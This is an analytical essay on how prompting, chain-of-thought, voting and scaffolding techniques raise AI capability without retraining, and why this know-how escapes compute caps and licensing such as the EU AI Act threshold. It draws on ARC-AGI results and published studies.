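# Why published prompting and scaffolding know-how resists licensing and compute caps

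## What elicitation know-how is, and what licences and caps attach to

In AI, elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do. People do this by wording requests better, giving the model tools, wrapping it in software that calls it many times, using more computation on each answer, or adding a short round of training. Elicitation know-how is the knowledge of how to do these things, whether it is written down as a prompt, a paper, a program or a training method, and most of it is public.

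Laws on powerful AI mostly apply to the model, its training run, the chips or the firm. A licence is official permission to train, hold or deploy a model. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train one. Neither applies to text that makes an existing model better at a task. How much this omission matters depends on how much such text improves performance and whether anything can slow its spread.

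### One puzzle and one model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which hold what it has learned. Using the model after training does not change them. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Users of other models send their requests to machines that the developer controls.

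Such a model could be tested on the Game of 24, a puzzle that *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses as an example. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 out of them with ordinary arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

The simplest approach is to type in the numbers and ask for the formula. The model then has to start writing the formula before it has tried anything out. Better prompting changes only the input text, not the model's weights. The user puts a few solved puzzles before the question or asks the model to show its working. Each answer then takes somewhat more compute because the model reads or writes more text.

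A scaffold (also called a harness) is software that calls a model repeatedly, stores information between calls and gives the model tools. Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold from 2023, prompts the model for possible first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. In separate calls, the program prompts the model to rate how promising each set of remaining numbers is. It then drops the poor ones, such as 10, 13 and 13, which cannot lead to a solution, and continues from the rest. Each call handles one small question, and the program keeps track of the search. Davidson and colleagues count about 70 positions per puzzle at four calls each, or roughly 280 calls, and estimate that the whole search takes more than 100 times the computation of a single worked answer. All of that is inference compute, meaning computation spent on using a model rather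 than training it.

A different scaffold, which gives the model a code interpreter, achieves the same result with far less effort. The model can write a short program that tries all 7,680 ways to order four numbers, pick three operations and place the brackets.

A reasoning recipe does change the weights. It is a published method of further training that teaches a model to work through long chains of intermediate steps. In a simple version, the model attempts thousands of puzzles, a program checks the arithmetic, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Afterwards the model tries out moves and backtracks when given only the question. The know-how is still a procedure that fits in a paper, but following it produces a new model and involves a training run that a regulator could in principle count.

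Developers can sometimes train the benefit of a scaffold into a model's weights, after which the scaffold no longer matters. But in the experiments of *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to absorb what a scaffold had added still performed worse than a scaffolded model of the same size. Larger models, longer chains of reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that some search scaffolds can do things that a model with a short chain of reasoning cannot. That argument rests on an unproven assumption from complexity theory (roughly, that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every search problem that a machine with very little memory can). If the assumption holds, an examiner who tests only the bare model can miss capabilities, however carefully they question it.

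### What the law counts

The most prominent compute threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and it classifies such a model as one with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of 27 July 2026).

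A provider above the threshold needs no licence and faces no cap, but must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider may also argue that its model does not deserve the label, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. So compute is a first filter, and capability decides the final classification, at least on paper. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

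In an annex to its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. This includes the main training run, fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on selected material) and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away. Providers need not count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. They may also leave out computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique.

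That last phrase is close to a definition of know-how. A laboratory may use an enormous amount of computation to find out which recipe works, but none of it counts towards the model that finally uses the recipe, or towards the model of a stranger who reads about it. The Commission probably had little choice, since nobody can say how much of a lesson went into which model.

Go back to the puzzle. The solved examples, the tree search and the code interpreter all add zero to the training compute of the model. The reasoning recipe adds something, but somebody who applies it to another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, as the European Commission reads the Act. (The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.)

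Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical developments, such as "algorithmic improvements", make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Amending the threshold would change which models the rule covers, but prompts and scaffolds would still not count towards it.

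Other rules apply to chips, through export controls, or to firms, through duties on the companies that develop the largest models. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "model-level governance" for measures that start from a particular model's capabilities, and argue that these work less well as more of the progress comes from outside the model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, a developer with an interest in where the duties fall. They would keep model-level rules and add others.

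### Why a prompt does not behave like a chip

A chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Making more chips takes factories and a great deal of money, customs officers can stop shipments, and inspectors can count the chips in a building. Prompts and papers, by contrast, are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from another's, and copying them costs almost nothing. If a publisher retracts an article or a website deletes a program, readers still have the copies they saved and whatever they remember.

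Weights fall in between. They can also be copied perfectly, but the files are large, the developer of a closed model keeps them on guarded machines, and a thief still needs chips to run them.

Goemans and colleagues write that once a scaffold's recipe is known, "it proliferates freely", unlike a proprietary model. Secrecy can therefore protect a recipe until it is published, but hardly at all afterwards. Their claim is right about the written recipe but slightly too strong about the skill involved. They acknowledge that building and testing a complicated scaffold takes expertise and inference compute, although they also point to groups with few resources that managed it. Some of that expertise is never written down, such as which of a dozen prompts to try first or how to tell a stuck agent from a slow one. People acquire this tacit knowledge through practice and take it with them when they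 change jobs.

A model may also do much better with classified data or special hardware, an improvement that Goemans and colleagues call "asset gain". A government that holds such assets can withhold them, but it has no comparable control over the instructions for a tree search.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues converted improvements in test scores into training compute, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a quiz are not the same improvement. They measured the performance of a model trained with compute C, both with and without a technique. They then estimated C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would have needed to reach the improved score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

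They searched published results for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so training compute rose in proportion to size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) and solved examples in its prompt outscored the 175-billion version without examples. Adding examples therefore helped at least as much as a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute. On two other tests, it helped about as much as a twofold increase.

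The survey covered five types of technique. The table has one example of each, with figures from Davidson and colleagues.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other aids | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
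| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions and tests its own code | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Choice among solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts and submits the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
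| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests; over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey gave a gain of more than 5 times, and some more than 20, usually with fine-tuning that took under 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by a research organisation that took part in the study, gives the range as 5 to 20 times in its subtitle and 5 to 30 in its text. The data justify only a rough range. However, several techniques save training compute but use more for every answer. Even 200 times the compute per answer is little for someone who needs one dangerous answer, but it is a lot for someone who wants to serve millions of customers.

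The largest one-time use of compute in the survey, about 10% of the original model's training compute, is well under the one-third at which the EU would treat a modifier as a provider. It is also within the 30% error that the European Commission allows in an estimate of training compute.

The evidence is now dated, since the study is from December 2023 and covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Its numbers were rough even then, as the study acknowledges, because inventors of a technique choose tests on which it does well, and many of the comparison models were not trained to make the best use of their compute. The measure is also meaningless where extra training barely helps. For example, one fit for a combination of two techniques on a hard mathematics test gave a gain of 1,200,000. The study had too little data to give any figure for Tree of Thoughts, the scaffold in the puzzle.

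The gains of 20 for tools and 26 for examples cannot be multiplied into a gain of 520, because they were measured on different sets of tests, and no model improved by 520 on any task. Techniques also overlap on a single task. For example, once a program has tried all 7,680 formulas in the Game of 24, a tree search cannot find any more solutions. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well short of the product, and the little evidence they had suggests the same. When DeepMind added six refinements in turn to a small version of its programming model AlphaCode, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. The six refinements together were worth a gain of about 6.

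Gains can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) to match what the older one achieves with C. That paper covers training algorithms, but the same caution applies to prompts and scaffolds. A multiplier measured on a 2020 model may be too high or too low for a 2026 one.

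None of the newer estimates replaces the survey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a "purported" threefold yearly increase in effective training compute from techniques applied after training. It also repeats an older rule of thumb that a developer can cut training compute about tenfold by increasing inference compute somewhat more than tenfold. Goemans and colleagues give more recent individual cases. In one, a new way of combining many attempts brought a four-billion-parameter open model level with OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. But they still cite the 2023 study for the size of gains from specialised data, and they call for better metrics.

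The most recent measurement, from *TasteVal* (2026), shows a modest gain. In this test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, a more elaborate set-up around Anthropic's Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model at its highest reasoning setting, but its total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true effect. The result doesn't show that the gain has shrunk from a factor of 20 to 1.4, because *TasteVal* measures research efficiency rather than training compute saved, and its baseline model already reasons at length, whereas the 2023 survey mostly started from models with little or no help. Much of what counted as an enhancement in 2023 is now standard. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to yield less as models improve, and complex systems of agents and tools to yield more. That seems plausible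 to me, but only up to a point, and nobody has measured it broadly.

A proposal to slow the spread of such techniques could aim at secrecy, adoption or use. Secrecy means keeping the know-how from people, either by withholding it before publication or by suppressing it afterwards. Slowing adoption means delaying when a technique that people are free to read about reaches them in working form, for example from two weeks to two years. Restricting use means acting through whoever owns the chips, serves the model or answers for the firm. A government that fails completely at secrecy may still have some control over use. Everyone can read how Tree of Thoughts works, but running it takes a model and about 280 calls per puzzle, and a company sees every one of those calls unless the user has downloaded the weights.

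## Chain-of-thought prompting: a technique that fits in one sentence

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Adding one sentence to the prompt can be enough, and on some tests of school mathematics this roughly quadrupled a model's score.

### From a text game to a conference paper

Hobbyists were the first to discover chain-of-thought prompting. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page on the technique's history, early users of GPT-3 found it in July 2020, some of them while playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on the model. GPT-3 usually failed at problems such as multiplication when people asked for the answer directly, but it could often solve them if the player invented a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

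This took some skill. In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an early user described getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. One copy of the model returned the first number on the list, and another kept the running total. The user claimed that any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce this. But a reader who pasted a similar opening question got little more than advice to call a function named "recursive_sum()". Another commenter, apparently the post's author, admitted that finding the right prompts was hard and wrote, "I almost quit several times."

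Eighteen months after the hobbyists, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google tested the trick in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers already put a few solved examples before a question, but these usually gave only the answers. The team wrote out the reasoning in eight such examples by hand and did not retrain the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 18% when the examples gave only the answers and 57% when they included the reasoning. The previous record was 55%, set by researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-3 for the task and trained a second model to check its answers.

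Writing out steps should help because a model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it has little room to work out a long sum before it writes the first digit. If it writes down a partial result, it can read that result back. *NN Inner Monologue* calculates that a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a five-step problem correctly 59% of the time, and at 99% per step it succeeds 95% of the time. Wei and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. When they had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no content, it scored about the same as when it gave only the answer. The score was also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer.

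In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step". In one of their problems, half of a juggler's 16 balls are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the model has to count the blue golf balls. When the prompt ended by asking for the number, GPT-3 answered 8, the number of golf balls. When the prompt ended with the added sentence, GPT-3 wrote that half of the 16 balls, 8, are golf balls and that half of those, 4, are blue. A second call then gave the model the question and this reasoning and prompted it for the final number.

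They tried the sentence on 12 sets of problems, mostly with text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but somebody has to write those for each kind of task. Within two years, a technique that had taken a fiddly dialogue needed only a sentence that anyone could paste in.

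The sentence did not help everywhere. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. When asked where a well-used toy car was likely to be, the model wrote that the car would be in a child's room and the room in a house, and chose "house". Without the sentence, it had correctly chosen the child's room. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, also found large gains in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, writing out steps made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

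### Taking a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) adds a small program around the prompt. The program puts the same question to the model 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the reasoning differs, and returns the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency, works because correct lines of reasoning end at the same number, while wrong ones can end at many different numbers. Suppose 16 of the 40 attempts at the juggler problem end in 4, and the other 24 are spread over 8, 2, 12 and a few other numbers, with no more than ten on any of them. The vote returns 4, although most attempts were wrong. The method fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. It also needs answers that a program can compare, so it cannot choose among 40 essays.

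With worked examples in the prompt, voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a GPT-3 version trained on code from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters, went only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Kojima and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM, whose weights were the same throughout:

| Added to the GSM8K question | Score with one answer | Score with a majority vote |
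|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | not reported |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 17.9% | not reported |
| Eight examples with worked answers | 56.9% | 74.4% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt and a loop that takes a vote over repeated answers raised the model's success rate from one problem in eight to more than two in three. The sentence makes each answer a few dozen words longer, and the vote multiplies inference compute by about 40.

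This effect is hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain. Kojima and colleagues found that without the sentence, larger models did little better than smaller ones on these problems, so nobody could say how much more training would have had the same effect.

### What a test at release would have missed

In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak points out that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before Wei and colleagues published their chain-of-thought paper, and that the model was much more capable than people thought throughout that time. He concludes that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its public release.

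The original model does seem to have had the ability. Kojima and colleagues also tested the 2020 version of GPT-3, and the sentence steeply raised its MultiArith score at the largest size. (The jump from 17.7% to 78.7% belongs to the later version, so it does not measure what the 2020 model could do.) OpenAI had tested arithmetic too. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, the GPT-3 paper had already reported the weakness in multiplication, and the finding was correct for the way the testers had prompted the model.

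The 19 months overstate how hard the discovery was, though, because players of a text game made it within weeks of getting access. The long delay came between the forum posts and a careful measurement. A laboratory that had given a few hundred curious people two months with the model might well have found the trick before release. That would not have shown that there was nothing else to find, because, as *NN Inner Monologue* puts it, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

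People still find such tricks in models that are already on the market. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the start of a question before it has seen the end. In the second copy, every word comes after the complete question. In early 2025 they tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which they instructed not to reason. Repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and it never did significant harm. In the most extreme case, the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at picking the 25th name from a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. The researchers designed that task to demonstrate the effect, so the result across all 70 combinations is a better guide.

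### Newer models need the sentence less

Developers now train their models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and the models write out steps without being asked. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the old techniques still add on GSM8K. "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model without special reasoning training, still gained 14 points, from 67.3% to 81.4%.

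Worked examples, the stronger method in 2022, lowered scores for two of the three models. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from the standard training set, almost ten points less than with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts the model from the problem. Mathstral's developer had published a score of 77.1% using worked examples, so a widely used way of testing had made the model look weaker than it was, and an examiner who relied on the best prompt of 2022 would also have underestimated it.

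Voting has lost value too, at least on easy tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tried it on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Instead of counting votes, Loo used another model call to pick the most consistent answer. Twenty attempts per question improved the smaller model by 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, but used about 20 times the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). With 15 attempts, the larger model went from 98% to 99.6% on a mathematics test. Loo considers the extra attempts wasteful, and for a company paying for the tokens they usually are. But the larger model could gain at most two points, and its share of wrong answers fell by four-fifths. The study is small and, as Loo acknowledges, doesn't show how much voting helps on problems that the model often gets wrong.

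The evidence therefore supports only the claim that one famous sentence adds little on school mathematics to models that already reason, not that prompting no longer matters. Pushkin and colleagues used models from 2024 and Loo used models from 2025, so neither result is conclusive for the strongest systems of 2026.

### A model frozen by a cap

The sentence lost its value because developers retrained or replaced their models. A law that stopped them would also stop this decline. If a cap had ended all training in June 2020, with GPT-3 in service, the official record would still have shown a model that was poor at multiplication. Users would still have found the dialogue trick that July, and the cap would not have prevented the worked examples, the sentence or the vote. Each would have improved the same licensed model without a new training run for a regulator to count.

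A model frozen today would start from a different position. It already writes out its reasoning, so the known prompts have less left to add, and some new ones may overlap with what it does anyway. When Leviathan and colleagues told their models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in only 5 of 28 cases, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. That is mildly reassuring for a regulator. It gives no estimate of what an undiscovered technique might add, and the frozen model's developer could not build such a technique into the weights and then test the result. Users would apply it one by one, at different times and with different skill. (A cap that stopped only large training runs would still leave room for short ones that teach a model to reason.)

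A regulator also cannot assume that prompting won't improve small models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that worked examples helped only models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones produced fluent nonsense. But the Llama model that later gained 14 points from the sentence has only 8 billion parameters.

### What a ban would have to forbid

A list of forbidden phrases would fail immediately, because many different phrasings work. Kojima and colleagues tried nine that encourage reasoning, and all nine beat the question alone on MultiArith. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step", and "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%. Wei and colleagues had three people independently write the reasoning in the examples, and all three versions worked.

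The rule would therefore have to forbid any wording meant to get a model to write out its steps. That would cover a pupil who asks for an explanation of her homework and a teacher who pastes in eight solved exercises from a textbook. A company that serves a closed model could filter such requests, but it would block some of the most ordinary uses of its product. Nobody can filter what people type into an open-weight model on their own machines. And if a model reasons unprompted, there may be no telltale phrase to filter.

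A ban on publication would have a clearer target, the papers of 2022, but by then the method had been on public forums for a year and a half. *NN Inner Monologue* lists several groups that rediscovered it independently, under names such as "scratchpad". The 2022 papers added measurements that convinced other researchers and a version of the method that needed no skill, so suppressing them might still have delayed wide use by some months, until another group wrote up the same idea.

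## Scaffolds on the ARC-AGI puzzles: how much software adds to a fixed model

Adding a sentence to the prompt now does little to improve a model that already reasons, but building a program around the same model can still improve its performance a great deal. Some of the clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Outsiders have built scaffolds for these tests around commercial models whose weights they could neither see nor change. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, has checked the best entries on unpublished puzzles.

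The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI format in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts and no credit for a grid that is almost right. In one puzzle described by Land (2026) in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, coloured particles sit near the exhaust inside shapes like spaceships, and the rule moves them into a line in front of each ship's nose. At least two human testers solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. The leading models of the time scored under 5%, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

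### A loop that checks its guesses

Suppose a puzzle comes with three solved examples. In the first two, the input has one blue cell near the top, and the output has a blue line running from that cell down to the bottom edge. In the third, a grey bar lies in the way and the line stops on top of it. A typical scaffold would handle this puzzle as follows:

1. It sends the examples to the model and requests a program that turns each input into its output. The model writes one that draws a line from the blue cell to the bottom edge.
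2. It runs this program on the three inputs, which takes an ordinary computer and no model.
3. It compares the results with the known outputs. Two match, but in the third the line has gone straight through the grey bar.
4. It sends the program back to the model with a list of the wrong cells. The model's second version stops the line at the first occupied cell, and all three results match.
5. It has meanwhile started the same loop several more times from scratch. It runs all the finished programs on the new input and submits the two most common answers.

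ARC Prize (2025) calls this kind of procedure a refinement loop and has given such entries their own category on its leaderboard. The procedure depends heavily on the check in the third step. The examples come with correct outputs, so a few lines of code can detect a wrong guess without relying on the model to find it.

But the check covers only the examples. Land reports that in one puzzle, the examples show water running down the grid, and walls that block the water appear only in the test input. A program that ignores walls passes the check but gets the answer wrong. Most attempts in Land's system failed this way.

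### What outsiders got out of commercial models

In November 2025, the AI company Poetiq announced that its refinement loop had beaten every earlier result on ARC-AGI-2. TechTalks reported that Poetiq had connected its software to Google's new Gemini 3 within hours of the model's release. ARC Prize then verified the result. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% inside Poetiq's scaffold, at about $31 per puzzle. Deep Think, a mode Google sold that makes the model reason for much longer, scored 45% at $77 per puzzle.

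Poetiq published its code under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Running it mainly requires Python and paid access to the models (Poetiq, *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI*, 2025). Poetiq also reported a similar improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost, and later claimed 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The company said it had not trained or specially adjusted GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

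Johan Land, an independent researcher, did better still while working alone. Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from a text version of the puzzle, ten come from a picture of it, and the other eleven are programs. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system stops there to save money. Otherwise it puts all the candidates and their reasoning into one long prompt, and GPT-5.2 picks the two that seem most likely to be right. Three of these calls run in parallel, and a points system combines their choices.

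The table shows verified scores on the same set of 120 unpublished puzzles, with figures from ARC Prize and Land.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's extended mode | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, at its "X-High" reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version | 54.2% | $15.72 |
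| Land's system with three models | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's summary compares the 72.9% with 54.0% for a "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro, but the leaderboard in the same paper lists the 54.0% as Poetiq's scaffolded entry. GPT-5.2, the strongest single model in the system, is a better baseline. The scaffold scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about 20 times as much. ARC Prize did the scoring, but the result comes from a single run and the paper was not peer reviewed. Chance could shift a score on 120 puzzles by several points, but a shift of 20 is very unlikely.

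The verified run cost about $4,700, which one person with savings could afford. A user with a single hard problem would pay about $39.

The table also shows that a scaffold's lead may be brief. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Poetiq's record and nearly matched it without any scaffold, for a sixteenth of the price. Land expects the same to happen to the newer system as models improve. A cap on new models would have preserved Poetiq's lead only until somebody wrote a better scaffold, and Land was already testing one on earlier models that autumn.

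### Know-how or just more computation

Someone could object that Land simply bought 20 times as much thinking. The prices in the table suggest otherwise. OpenAI's customers could pay eight times as much for GPT-5.2 Pro and get 1.3 points more than from GPT-5.2. Deep Think cost Google's customers two and a half times as much as Poetiq's scaffold and solved fewer puzzles. So it matters a great deal how a system spends its inference compute. (Price is a crude measure of computation, since it includes the vendor's margin. Failed calls also seem to have inflated Land's bill. In a run on the public puzzles, which cost only $19.69 per puzzle, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed.)

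A cleaner test keeps the candidate answers fixed and changes only how the program chooses among them. Land did this for the public run, which had 167 test inputs because some puzzles contain more than one. The full system solved 128 of them, while a simple majority vote over the same candidates would have solved 120, or 72%. Seven of the eight additional solutions were correct candidates that the judging calls selected but the vote would have rejected. In the most striking of these cases, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one candidate was right. For the eighth solution, GPT-5.2 combined parts of several wrong answers into a right one. Judging accounted for 13% of the cost.

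Most of the gain must therefore come from having many varied candidates, where know-how is harder to separate from computation. The system produced all 29 candidates on 130 of the test inputs, and on 15 of those only one of the three formats (text, picture or program) led to a correct answer. One puzzle, in which the solver has to find a small region and enlarge it, was solved by seven of ten picture attempts, one of eight text attempts and none of the eleven programs. Another 29 programs might have cost as much as the whole mixture and still not solved it. But Land never ran the decisive comparison, in which GPT-5.2 would answer each puzzle 29 times in a single format and a program would count the votes. A full run costs about $2,400, and one person was funding the work.

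Some of the know-how needed no extra computation. Writing the grids as comma-separated values worked better than eight other notations, and a poor choice lowered performance by roughly a tenth. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. Detailed instructions, such as to list the objects first, look for symmetry or follow named stages, made results worse on the hardest puzzles. Land suggests that the model uses its reasoning to follow the instructions, and that all the candidates then contain the same mistake. That is plausible, but the evidence is impressions from months of development, without controlled figures.

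Usually only the developer knows about failed attempts like these, and they make up much of the tacit knowledge that is supposed to slow imitators. Land published them along with the source code and more than seven million lines of logs from the public run. A newcomer can now skip months of trial and error, at least on this kind of puzzle.

The two outsiders used different methods. Poetiq's software improves an answer over several rounds. Land tried a related approach, in which a first call produces hints for a second, but dropped it because the hints made the candidates too similar. In the verified run, Land's program candidates were also written without the cycle of running and revising code, because the privacy setting used for OpenAI's models disabled tools. Very different scaffolds can evidently raise the same models' scores by 20 points or more, so it is hard to say what a rule against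 "the" technique would cover.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A much larger gap appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This version replaces the static grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored at most 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

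ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike. From one move to the next it carries forward only the visible notes that the model has written for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users, and it shortens a long conversation by compaction, which means replacing the older parts with a condensed version. Four of the six reasoning settings were:

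| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More computation cannot explain this gap, because the adapter runs did better and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that the model solved in both harnesses.

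Two months earlier, Bigio and Sanders had described the mechanism for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

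Astra's 37 points overstate the value of elicitation know-how. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs its own products that way, so part of the gap comes from a handicap in the Standard harness. The adapter also relies on an OpenAI service. Anyone who has read the post can turn on the two settings, but an outsider cannot copy the hidden reasoning. OpenAI could also withdraw the feature, whereas nobody can withdraw Land's prompts.

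TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the older model's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model accounted for about 55 points of the improvement and the change of harness for the other 37.

### What a search loop can compute

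It is a little odd that such simple programs help models that can already do advanced mathematics. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, by Gai, Block and Risteski, offers an explanation based on the task of deciding whether a driver can get from a starting point to a destination on a map of one-way streets.

In the scaffolded version, the model only answers questions of the form "Is there a street from this junction to that one?", which it can look up on the map. The program keeps a list of the junctions the driver can reach, queries the model about the streets leading out of each, and adds every new junction to the list. When the list stops growing, the destination is either on it or out of reach. A map with N junctions takes at most N² questions, or 10,000 for 100 junctions, and the program needs only a few bits of memory per junction.

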